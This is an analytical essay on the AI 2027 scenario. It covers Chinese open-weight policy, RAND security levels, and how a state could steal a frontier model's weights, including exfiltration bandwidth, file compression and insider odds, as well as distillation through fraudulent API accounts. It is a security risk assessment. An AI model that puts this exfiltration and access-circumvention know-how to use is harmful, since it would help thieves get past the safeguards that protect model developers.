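The need for revenue is the oldest pressure on Chinese labs to close their models. ChinaTalk estimates that Gulf investors have put about $100 million into the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years, and it is hard to charge for a model that competitors can host for less. In April, ChinaTalk expected commercial pressure to push the leading labs towards closed models. Since then, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have all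 published the weights of new flagship models, so the forecast has been right mainly about Alibaba so far.

Models' hacking ability is a newer pressure on open-weight releases, because a developer cannot switch off a model running on someone else's computer. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson write that the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. They also write that Chinese developers have responded to this pressure. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3, and Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.

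Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and measured the effect on a hacking test called xdev-bench-hard. An unrestricted version solved 90.5% of the problems. The published version failed twice as often but still solved 81%. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can also try to train the missing skills back in.

Beijing could order companies to stop publishing model weights, and it has taken steps in that direction. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. American models such as Claude Mythos Preview had added to the officials' concern.

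On 16 October two ministries proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out how the draft treats large models. A company would need a licence to export the weights or source code of a model that meets any of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
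- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

Selling access through an app or an online service would need no licence. Technology that is already public would also be exempt, and open-source releases might qualify for automatic licences. A new model is not public until its developer publishes it, so its release would depend on how automatic those licences are. An official could block a release by leaving the application unanswered. Thorbecke reads the proposal in much the same way in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is showing it can stop open releases, though it is not doing so now.

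The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes the commerce ministry as wanting to prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control". Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking in Asia, offered Ding and Anderson a different explanation, that Beijing increasingly sees these skills as strategic assets because Chinese models are catching up with American ones. Li was not discussing AI 2027, but his explanation closely matches Dean's reason for expecting openness to end.

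The rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But one part took effect at once, requiring companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology on the draft list. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights to foreign users as an example.

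Two release decisions followed within a month. Moonshot published a model 40% above the draft's proposed size limit, and nobody stopped it. Twelve days later Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which is smaller, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Alibaba may have been reacting to the draft, but it had also been moving its best models behind a paywall for over a year, so money is at least as likely a reason.

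### A test for the months ahead

The number of open releases can mislead, because a company can publish many small models while keeping its good ones closed. A better test is to compare each company's best published model with the best one it sells or uses in-house, and to watch whether the gap grows. The table makes this comparison for late November 2026, counting only models that customers can use.

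| Company | Best model with published weights | Best paid model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | The same | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | The same | None (the weights came 12 days after the paid launch) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, August | Qwen4-Max, November | About three and a half months |

Benchmarks give a second measure of Alibaba's gap. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Qwen3.8-Max 69.3, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, which takes the figures from Alibaba's own charts. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, its best model, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scored about the same, at 75.5. One company's decision to withhold its weights therefore changes little while a rival of similar strength still publishes its own.

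This also helps distinguish commercial closing from the kind in AI 2027. Companies that close for money should do so one at a time, and those that stay open will try to win over the users of those that close. If the state were pulling the best models into a national project, the gap should widen at most of the leading companies within a few months of each other, whatever their business plans. By late November 2026 that had not happened.

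Internal models are harder to check. Moonshot's two hacking scores are a rare case of a Chinese company revealing how much stronger its unreleased version is, and they show that a gap can exist in one skill and not in others. An outsider should therefore compare hacking, coding and research skills separately. Longer waits between a paid launch and the release of the weights, or flagships released without a technical report, would also be warning signs.

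### What open weights change in the story

If Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, American spies have much less to steal. Dean assumes that up to 1% of the people with access to the Chinese project's secrets spy for the United States, and that the last of them loses access in May 2027. In reality, much of what such spies would look for is on Hugging Face, along with reports explaining how the developers trained their models. Spies could still look for training data, failed experiments and unannounced models.

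Sabotage is also less useful against open-weight models. In AI 2027, the President responds to the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks on DeepCent. Such attacks could slow the training of the next model but could not destroy one that thousands of people had already copied.

Publishing also spreads capability to American companies such as Cursor, which could build on Kimi K2.5 as easily as any firm in Beijing could. A country that publishes its best model cannot hold a lead with it for long, because its rivals can download it the same day. China loses little this way while it is behind, but it would lose a great deal if it were ahead. Dean's expectation that openness ends near the frontier is therefore sound, though his date for guarding weights has turned out too early.

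DeepCent could not publish Agent-2, or a model closely derived from it, without giving it to every American rival of OpenBrain. A Chinese project built on stolen weights would therefore have to keep its best models secret, even if it went on releasing smaller ones. Companies with hundreds of thousands of foreign developers using their models could not stop releasing their flagships unnoticed, so the change would give outsiders some warning of the kind of project AI 2027 describes.

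### Could open models keep a leading company in check?

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against the hope that freely available models will stop any one company or country from becoming too powerful. The opinions are his own and not necessarily those of his co-authors. He puts the leading companies one or two years ahead of the best open models and expects the takeoff to last only a year or two. By the time the leaders pass human level, he thinks, open models will be only somewhat better than the best AI of April 2025 and far too weak to restrain a superintelligence.

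He overestimated the gap. By the measurements described earlier, open models trailed released American models by three to six months and internal ones by perhaps seven to nine. Kimi K2.5 passed o3, the best AI of April 2025, about nine months after o3's release, well before any takeoff.

Alexander's conclusion still holds despite this error if the takeoff is as fast as in the story. In the story's summer of 2027, a two-month lag already equals two to four years of ordinary progress in algorithms, so a six-month lag would leave open models too far behind to catch up. The lag might also grow. Alexander expects the leading companies to release few models during the takeoff because they would rather use their chips for research. Open developers would then have fewer American models to learn from, and could no longer distill anything newer than the last public release.

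If the takeoff lasts five years or more, the same six-month lag matters much less. Rival companies, universities and smaller governments could run models nearly as good as the leader's, and use them to find security holes or check the leader's claims. They would still need hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100s, and a leader with a fifth of the world's compute could run far more copies of its own model. Open weights would help other institutions compete with the leader, but they would not put individuals on equal terms with it.

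Alexander's forecast about hacking has held up better than his estimate of the gap. He expected that once AI became good at cyberwarfare, companies like Meta and DeepSeek would come under pressure to stop releasing models until they were sure nobody could adapt them for hacking. That pressure came in 2026, from both Beijing and security researchers. So far it has done more to change what Chinese developers put into their open models than to stop them from publishing.

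## Judging whether China could steal a leading model's weights

In AI 2027, DeepCent would have no model to keep secret if China had not stolen one. Whether China could steal a real American company's weights depends on how well the company guards them and how much Beijing would spend to get them. The usual way to compare the two is a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and AI 2027 uses it throughout.

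### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorted attackers into five classes by budget, skill and time, and gave each class a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can probably stop attackers of the third class or weaker. The table follows the summary in Dean's security supplement.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget, up to | Time | Team |
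|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | $1,000 | Days | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | $10,000 | Weeks | – |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | Months | About 10 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by intelligence agencies | $10 million | A year | About 100 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 |

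RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore a rough guide to what a given defence can stop, and they are least reliable at the high end, where AI 2027 relies on them most.

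Dean's test is stricter than RAND's. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can "likely thwart" the third class of attacker. Dean says a company's weights are protected at a given level only if the company has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from stealing them within two months. A company that just met this test would still face a 26% chance of theft over a year if attackers made six such attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success.

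### Why OpenBrain loses Agent-2

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is at SL2 in early 2026 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. Dean still puts it at SL3 in December 2026 and April 2027, before and after the February theft. The Chinese operation belongs to the fifth class of attacker, which can have a thousand times the budget and a hundred times the people of the attackers SL3 is meant to withstand.

The theft therefore does not require a mistake by OpenBrain, because a company at SL3 is not expected to be able to stop a top-priority state operation. Anyone who disputes the theft has to argue that the leading American company will be well above SL3 by early 2027, that Beijing will not give the operation top priority, or that SL3 protects better than RAND's scale implies.

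In the theft scene, the attackers steal the whole file in under two hours by copying about 4% of it from each of about 25 servers. Russia's attempt fails because it started late and had not placed people where it needed them. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, China has spies in each of the leading American companies and again steals Agent-2, without much subtlety.

### The size of the file

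The original version of AI 2027 describes the stolen file as about 2.5 terabytes, containing five trillion parameters at half precision. These figures are inconsistent, because half precision uses two bytes per parameter, so five trillion parameters take up 10 terabytes. A 2.5-terabyte file would leave only four bits for each. The current web version gives the size as about 3 terabytes and drops the parameter count.

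Dean's supplement gives a third set of figures, with a frontier model's weights at 8 terabytes in December 2026 and 10 terabytes in April 2027, at one byte per parameter. On those figures, Agent-2 would be about 9 terabytes in February, three times the figure in the current scene. Ten terabytes is the safer number for testing the claim because it matches both the corrected arithmetic and the supplement.

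A 3-terabyte file is also small by the standards of late 2026. The open weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter.

### How limits on outgoing data change the theft

The size matters because a thief has to move the whole file out of the building, which takes as long as the file's size divided by the speed at which data can leave. In the story, the 25 servers each send up to about 1 gigabyte a second, or up to about 25 in total.

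| Total speed of outgoing data | 2.5-terabyte file | 10-terabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabytes a second (the story) | Under 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabyte a second | 42 minutes | Just under 3 hours |
| 100 megabytes a second | 7 hours | 28 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 3 days | 12 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 29 days | 116 days |

At the story's transfer speed, the error in the file size doesn't matter, because either version would leave within minutes, well under two hours. It matters once a company limits its outgoing data, because a file four times as large takes four times as long. Stealing 10 terabytes takes more than two hours if the total transfer speed is below about 1.4 gigabytes a second.

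AI 2027 estimates that a similar attempt would take more than three months once OpenBrain closes many of its fast outside connections. For a 10-terabyte file, that means a total speed below about 1.3 megabytes a second, slower than many home internet connections. The story describes closing these connections as a relatively quick fix that slows progress only a little.

If the fix is quick and cheap, it is hard to see why OpenBrain had not made it before February. Dean calls restricting fast connections out of data centres the main challenge of reaching SL3, and he puts OpenBrain at SL3 by December 2026. Yet the data centre in the theft scene can still send out about 100 gigabytes a second. RAND does not require hardware-enforced limits until SL4, so the scene fits RAND's version of SL3 but conflicts with Dean's. If OpenBrain had met Dean's standard, the theft would probably have taken weeks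 instead of hours.

A slow theft gives the defenders weeks to notice. OpenBrain also updates Agent-2 every day, so a copy that takes three months to collect is three months old when it is complete. In the story, OpenBrain has moved on to Agent-3 by then.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would not work and would badly hamper legitimate use. Each group could be right about different data centres. OpenAI said in October 2025 that developers were putting six billion tokens a minute through its service. If a tenth of those were answers, at about four bytes a token, the answers would total 40 megabytes a second. A limit that allowed that much traffic from one site would, in principle, let 10 terabytes out in about three days.

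A data centre that serves the public therefore cannot set its limit as low as the one in the story, though one that only does research can set it much lower. Agent-2 is an in-house model, which makes it easier to protect, but AI 2027 points out that the sites training it have to exchange weights quickly with each other. OpenBrain keeps those links open and adds more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption.

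### How likely an insider is

The theft in AI 2027 depends on someone with the right access, who may be willing, coerced or unaware of helping. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the director of the RAND centre that produced the study, doubts that the head of any leading lab has 50 employees and could be 98% sure of each that they would not steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, the chance that at least one would steal them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

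Dean assumes that 1% of the OpenBrain staff with access to important secrets work for China at the peak in 2026. He also asked a small group of security specialists how likely it was that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government had chosen them to avoid it. Their average answer was 51%. If each researcher's chance of being compromised is independent of the others', the same formula gives a rate of 0.36% per person, about a third of Dean's.

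| People with access | 0.36% each (the specialists) | 1% each (Dean) | 2% each (Nevo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7% | 18% | 33% |
| 50 | 16% | 39% | 64% |
| 250 | 59% | 92% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Each cell gives the chance of at least one insider. In the story, about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do, and Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company worked directly with model weights in late 2024. With either number of people, at least one insider is more likely than not, even at the lowest rate. With 20 people, roughly the number some of RAND's experts demanded, the insider risk drops to a level a company could accept.

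These figures overstate the chance of a theft, because not everyone who knows about a model can copy it. At SL3, RAND wants employees to work with weights only through restricted software, with more than one person approving sensitive steps. Dean's 1% is also the rate for people who leak research secrets, which they can carry out in their heads. He bases it on the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. He estimates that about half a percent of the project's thousand most important employees were spies, and adjusts the rate upwards as China takes more interest.

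### What the expert polls add

Dean supports his security forecasts with two polls. In November 2024, organisers at FAR.Labs, an AI safety workspace in Berkeley, polled the 30 participants of a workshop on AI security, and 27 answered. Of those, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a frontier model from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Seventeen of the 27 agreed that no AI company would reach SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped.

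A result of 21 out of 27 is weaker evidence for AI 2027 than it looks, because people who attend a workshop on AI security are more likely than other experts to think AI security is a serious problem. The statement is also broader than the scenario, covering any state, any American company with a frontier model, and a period ending almost three years after the scenario's theft.

Even someone who agrees with the workshop could reasonably think that the theft in the story is unlikely to have happened by its date. If the participants who agreed put the chance of a theft before 2030 at between 50 and 80%, and the risk is the same every month, the chance of a theft by the end of February 2027 would be about 27 to 51%. The chance of a theft by China would be lower, and the chance of China stealing the leading company's best model would be lower still. The risk probably also grows as models become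 more valuable, which would move more of it into later years.

The second poll took place on a video call in January 2025 and had only ten participants. Dean gives its response rate as 90%, so some averages may rest on nine answers. With so few people, one participant who changed an answer from 0 to 100% would move the average by ten points or more. Dean also changed some of the results before using them:

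- The group put the chance that the American government would discover a theft of weights in 2027 within a month at 46.9%. Dean raised this slightly, and in the story the government knows almost at once.
- It gave a 41.5% chance that the huge Stargate data centre project, or one of similar size, would reach SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this as well and has OpenBrain reach SL5 around the end of 2027.
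- It gave a 32.8% chance that, after China stole a model with a perfect score on a hacking test, the government would step in urgently and bring security up to SL5 within six months. Dean settled on 12 months.

Dean made the first two changes because AI moves faster and the government is more involved in his scenario than the participants would have assumed. That is a fair reason, but the adjusted numbers are his own forecasts, not the group's. His changes do not make the theft more likely, since they give the Americans better detection and security. They matter more for what happens afterwards, because China's belief that it has only one chance depends on OpenBrain noticing the theft.

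### What is publicly known about theft from AI companies

The clearest proven case of theft involves trade secrets rather than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023, while setting up a company in China, he had copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers. To convict him of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew his acts would benefit the Chinese state.

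Two thousand pages of plain text take up a few megabytes, around a millionth of the size of Agent-2, so the case supports the story's account of stolen know-how better than its account of stolen weights. Google took about a year and a half to catch him. In an earlier case, Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's car project, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets before he left for a Chinese carmaker. Both men were insiders, and neither case shows that the Chinese government ordered the theft.

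Past operations show what Chinese state hackers can do against other important targets. In 2009 and 2010 they broke into Google and other American companies in a campaign called Operation Aurora and took trade secrets. American officials also blame China for stealing about 22 million people's personal records from the government's personnel office, a theft that came to light in 2015. The records included background checks, which would help anyone looking for employees to recruit or threaten. By the end of 2024 a group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies.

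The intrusion most relevant to AI happened in 2023 at Microsoft, which was running OpenAI's models on its cloud. Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, and the State Department noticed before Microsoft did. A government review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

Chinese hackers have moved large amounts of data before. According to a National Security Agency document that Der Spiegel published in 2015, they took about 50 terabytes of American military data. That is five times the larger estimate for Agent-2, although they took it from many organisations over several years. China can also build up a stock of unknown software flaws with little effort. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules require researchers to report the flaws they find to the government,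 which passes them to its hackers. He added that machine learning software is unusually insecure because the industry is in a hurry.

Outsiders have also got into AI companies. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company thought he was a private individual. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The following month Bloomberg reported that a small group had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission through a contractor's access. The group did not have the model's weights.

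RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, in which someone leaked the weights of one of the most capable models of its time. The models were Meta's LLaMA, leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, leaked in 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak was a break-in. A company's own security can help less as more people have a copy of the weights.

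By late 2026, no state was publicly known to have stolen a leading closed model's weights. This is only weak evidence that such thefts are very hard. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know about, and RAND adds that most intrusions by such groups last years before anyone finds them. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that a state had already stolen such weights, and a one in three chance that the public would have heard about it if so. The lack of public reports should then lower their estimate only to about 14%.

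The lack of publicly known cases does count against the stronger claim that states steal weights routinely. If they did, at least one case would probably have come out through a court, a defector or a company's disclosure.

### What the labs say about their own security

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its strongest models, under a standard it calls ASL-3. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In AI 2027, OpenBrain takes this measure only after Agent-2 is stolen. Anthropic did not claim it could stop the most capable states.

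Anthropic's standard also leaves out employees who already have access to the systems that process the weights, or can request it, a change the company made shortly before the standard took effect. RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so Anthropic's public commitment in 2025 was somewhat weaker than SL3 on the route that the thieves use in AI 2027. Dean had expected this, writing that insider risk was probably keeping companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, although an older company like Google might already be at SL3.

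OpenAI also tightened its security in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. The Financial Times reported in July that the company had restricted which employees could see or discuss sensitive projects, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked systems from connecting to the internet without approval. If the report is right, AI 2027's theft scene was out of date within months of publication, at least in how easily data could be sent out of the company.

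Google DeepMind's safety policy uses RAND's security levels. The 2025 version recommends SL3 for a model that roughly doubles the speed of AI progress, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of an AI research team. Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic research, which roughly doubles the overall pace of AI progress. The policy would therefore recommend SL3 for a model like Agent-2, the same level OpenBrain has when China steals it. According to the policy, a higher level would bring its full benefit only if the whole industry adopted it.

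Outsiders have generally been less confident than the labs. A study by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had worked for the State Department, concluded that every leading American AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese espionage, TIME reported in April 2025. Some insiders agree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and took only a few lines of code, and that people trying to steal them might be succeeding.

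SL3 is therefore a reasonable, perhaps slightly generous, guess for the leading American company in early 2027. Companies have moved faster than AI 2027 expected to limit outgoing data, but more slowly to guard against insiders. OpenBrain's move from SL3 to SL5 within a year looks much too fast, since RAND expects that some of the necessary measures could take years. A real American company that had just lost its best model would probably remain exposed to theft for longer than OpenBrain does.

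### Whether the theft would fail, or never happen

One argument that defenders would stop such a theft is that a 10-terabyte file is hard to hide, and a company that limits its outgoing connections can stretch the transfer from two hours to weeks. Some of RAND's experts thought much the same a year before AI 2027 came out, though they were not discussing the scenario. This is a good argument against the scene as written, but a weaker one against a theft by a patient state with a large budget, because limiting outgoing data does not stop someone from physically carrying out a copy. AI 2027 concedes this, since even after OpenBrain's fix, American intelligence agencies are confident only that they would see a more invasive operation coming.

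In AI 2027, DeepCent can't use distillation as a substitute for stealing Agent-2's weights, because OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, where DeepCent can't query it. Chinese companies can learn from other American models through distillation, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, according to three American security agencies, this happens on an industrial scale.

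Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, expects "worse information security" in the United States than AI 2027 depicts. He also expects companies to keep fewer secrets, because employees and chief executives like to talk about their successes. He expects China to have several spies in every major Western lab in the spring of 2027, but he doubts that it would have used up those spies to steal Agent-2's weights by February.

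His reason is that stealing weights means losing spies, and stealing ideas mostly doesn't. He thinks Chinese leaders are happy to take all the algorithmic improvements they can get, but less willing to lose agents for a single file. The story supports him on the loss of agents, since Beijing has only one source left inside OpenBrain after the theft. The proven public cases also fit his view, because they involve know-how. He adds that anyone who wants a model like Agent-1 can get the weights of a comparable one for free a few months later.

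That last point depends on how long American companies hold their models back. If models as good as Agent-2 reach the market in May 2027, as Harms expects, China would sacrifice its network to gain about three months. If the leading company instead kept its best model in-house for a year and used it to speed up its own research, China would lose much more by waiting, and the theft would look more worthwhile. AI 2027 assumes companies hold models back for a long time and Harms assumes a short time, so the delay between internal use and public release is one of the better things to watch.

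Harms also thinks the theft matters less to the plot than it seems. If China had begun to nationalise its AI labs by early 2027 and the CIA had noticed, he would expect Washington to react much as it does to the theft in the story. Without the theft, though, China's lag would not fall from six months to two, at least not for the reason AI 2027 gives.

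## What stolen weights would be worth, and why only one theft

A thief who copies a leading model's weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. They can run as many copies as their chips allow, remove the maker's safeguards and continue the training, as DeepCent does with Agent-2. They don't get more chips, the maker's training methods and data, or the maker's next model.

### What a thief can do with the file

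Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he calls hastily written, that several of the possible motives are weak. A state could not make money by selling access to the stolen model, because the original company has more chips and lower costs. It might sell the weights to another government for $100 million or more, but he doubts even that if free models are only a couple of months behind. He sees real value in a model that the company still keeps in-house, provided it speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could use it on its own research at once.

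OpenBrain's latest Agent-1 makes its algorithmic research twice as fast by January 2027 as it would be without AI, and Agent-2 makes it three times as fast. DeepCent is six months behind, so its own best model in February should make its research 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it would be without AI. Switching to the stolen Agent-2 therefore makes DeepCent's research 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it was with its own model.

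The file also reveals something about how OpenBrain works, though according to Banerjee, weights show little beyond a model's architecture, meaning its internal layout. He makes an exception for a model that keeps learning while in use or has read the company's internal documents, because a thief could get secrets out of it by asking. Agent-2 might be such a model, since OpenBrain updates it every day and trains it on research tasks. A commenter under Banerjee's post doubted that a thief could get a model to reveal the methods behind it, and AI 2027 doesn't rely on the thieves doing so.

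The stolen model is worth much less to a thief with few chips. Holding just one copy of a 10-terabyte file fills the memory of 125 H100s. AI 2027 makes a similar point about Russia, whose spies routinely steal American algorithmic secrets but get little use from them because the country has no notable AI project of its own.

China does have a project, but its speed depends on its chips. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of talent and compute, that doubling both researchers and compute doubles the speed of research. Here the researchers are copies of the stolen model, and the number of copies also depends on chips. Two labs with the same model and methods would then progress in proportion to their compute. In August 2027 DeepCent has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20%, so DeepCent would progress half as fast, as the story describes.

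With the chips China actually has in late 2026, it would gain less from the theft. A project that pooled two-thirds of them would have about 4% of the world's compute, against 15 to 20% for the American leader, so it would work at a fifth to a quarter of the leader's pace. A single company of Alibaba's size would work at about a tenth of the leader's pace. Stealing weights without first pooling the chips would therefore give China a good model but very little speed.

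### How fast a stolen model loses value

The stolen file doesn't change after the theft, while OpenBrain keeps improving. The table compares Agent-2's research speed multiplier of 3 with OpenBrain's multiplier in later months.

| Month of 2027 | OpenBrain's multiplier | Agent-2's multiplier as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 100% |
| March | 4 | 75% |
| June | 10 | 30% |
| August | 25 | 12% |
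| September | 50 | 6% |

DeepCent reaches a multiplier of 10 in August because it has kept training the stolen model and still has help from inside OpenBrain. Before the Americans catch the last spy, China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The two-month lag therefore depends on stolen know-how as well as the stolen weights.

From August the gap opens again. In one month OpenBrain does 25 months' worth of ordinary research and DeepCent does 10. The difference is 15 months of ordinary research, which OpenBrain does in 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6 of a month, or about 18 days.

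The lag grows by less than 18 days a month at first, because DeepCent is still covering ground that OpenBrain covered more slowly in June and July. If OpenBrain's multiplier rose steadily from 10 to 25 between June and August, and both companies' multipliers then stayed the same, OpenBrain's lead would grow from 35 months of ordinary research in August to 80 in November, and the lag would grow from two months to about 3.2. AI 2027's race ending puts DeepCent three months behind in November, so its figures are consistent.

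This calculation may overstate DeepCent's progress. AI 2027 defines the multiplier relative to what the same company would do without AI, and a company with half the chips would probably be slower without AI too. If DeepCent's speed without AI is half of OpenBrain's, the gap grows each month by 20 months of ordinary research, which OpenBrain does in 24 days.

Outside a takeoff, a stolen model would keep its value for longer. At the speed of progress in 2026, a Chinese company six months behind the leader would need about that long to match the leader's stolen model. The model would be useful for most of that time, though stealing it would also be less urgent.

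### Why China does not steal again

AI 2027 gives China one successful theft. In a LessWrong discussion of the scenario, a reader called this naive, since the story's China is a determined attacker that already has insiders in place. One of the authors replied, almost certainly Dean, whom a colleague had called on to answer. He agreed that a later theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was "very plausible" and said the choice had been a toss-up. He remembered two main reasons for stopping at one:

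- OpenBrain and the American government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder, and make it take much longer to prepare.
- China is only two or three months behind through 2027, so another theft would gain it too little to justify the higher cost.

Another long reply came from someone who had commented on AI 2027 before its release but did not write it. The commenter was probably Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because the reader had addressed the question to him and Kokotajlo. The commenter defended the single theft on grounds of timing. In the story, the takeoff is so fast that China has time for only a few operations that each take a month or more. OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so two thefts would give China two-thirds of them.

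But Greenblatt guessed that China would steal again, and would probably get the full weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4, or at least the results of their post-training. He had become less optimistic about limits on outgoing data because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score), and because thieves might be able to compress a model more than he had thought. He still found a single theft plausible, but less likely. This is a reviewer's opinion, not a concession by the AI Futures Project, although Dean's reply comes close to one.

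The defence works best if it combines its two reasons. A second theft would gain China roughly its lag minus the time it takes to copy the file and get it running. After OpenBrain limits its outgoing data, copying takes more than three months. If China were two or three months behind, it would receive a model no better than its own, so it would have no reason to try.

That answer depends on the size of the file. If thieves could compress the 10-terabyte file to a quarter of its size without ruining the model, copying it at 1 megabyte a second would take 29 days instead of 116. If China were three months behind, it would then receive a model one month old and gain up to two months. In his own supplement, Dean expects frontier models to shrink after early 2027 as algorithms become more efficient, which would make limits on outgoing data less useful just when the story relies on them.

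Dean's claim that another theft would gain too little is hard to accept on its own. In the scenario's August 2027, two months of lag equal about three years of ordinary research, and Chinese leaders are worried enough to discuss action against Taiwan. An intelligence operation would be a much smaller step, which is presumably why the doves in Beijing suggest one. Banerjee also thinks thieves might get many chances, because security is hard.

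If the first theft succeeds, a second attempt is likely, and its success depends mostly on file size and on whether China can get people into a data centre. Repeated theft would not change the story much. China would probably stay one or two months behind instead of falling three months behind, and it would still lack the chips to overtake. The shorter lag would matter most in October, when the American committee would feel even less able to pause.

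### Learning from a model through paid access

The LessWrong reader also suggested that China could distill American models from their answers instead of stealing files. Chinese companies can do this with any American model that is on sale, and Anthropic has accused several of them of doing so on a large scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which can provide the scores for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within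 24 hours. Also in February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

The numbers grew over the year. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a June letter to lawmakers in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known campaign of this kind. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report in Internazionale, gives a much larger figure for Alibaba from Anthropic's September threat report. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* covers the claims about Moonshot, and the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal gives the figure for DeepSeek.

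| Anthropic's accusation | Company | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the three companies | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | (see above) | Not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | (see above) | Not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June |
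| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | 5,380 | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Two weeks in July |

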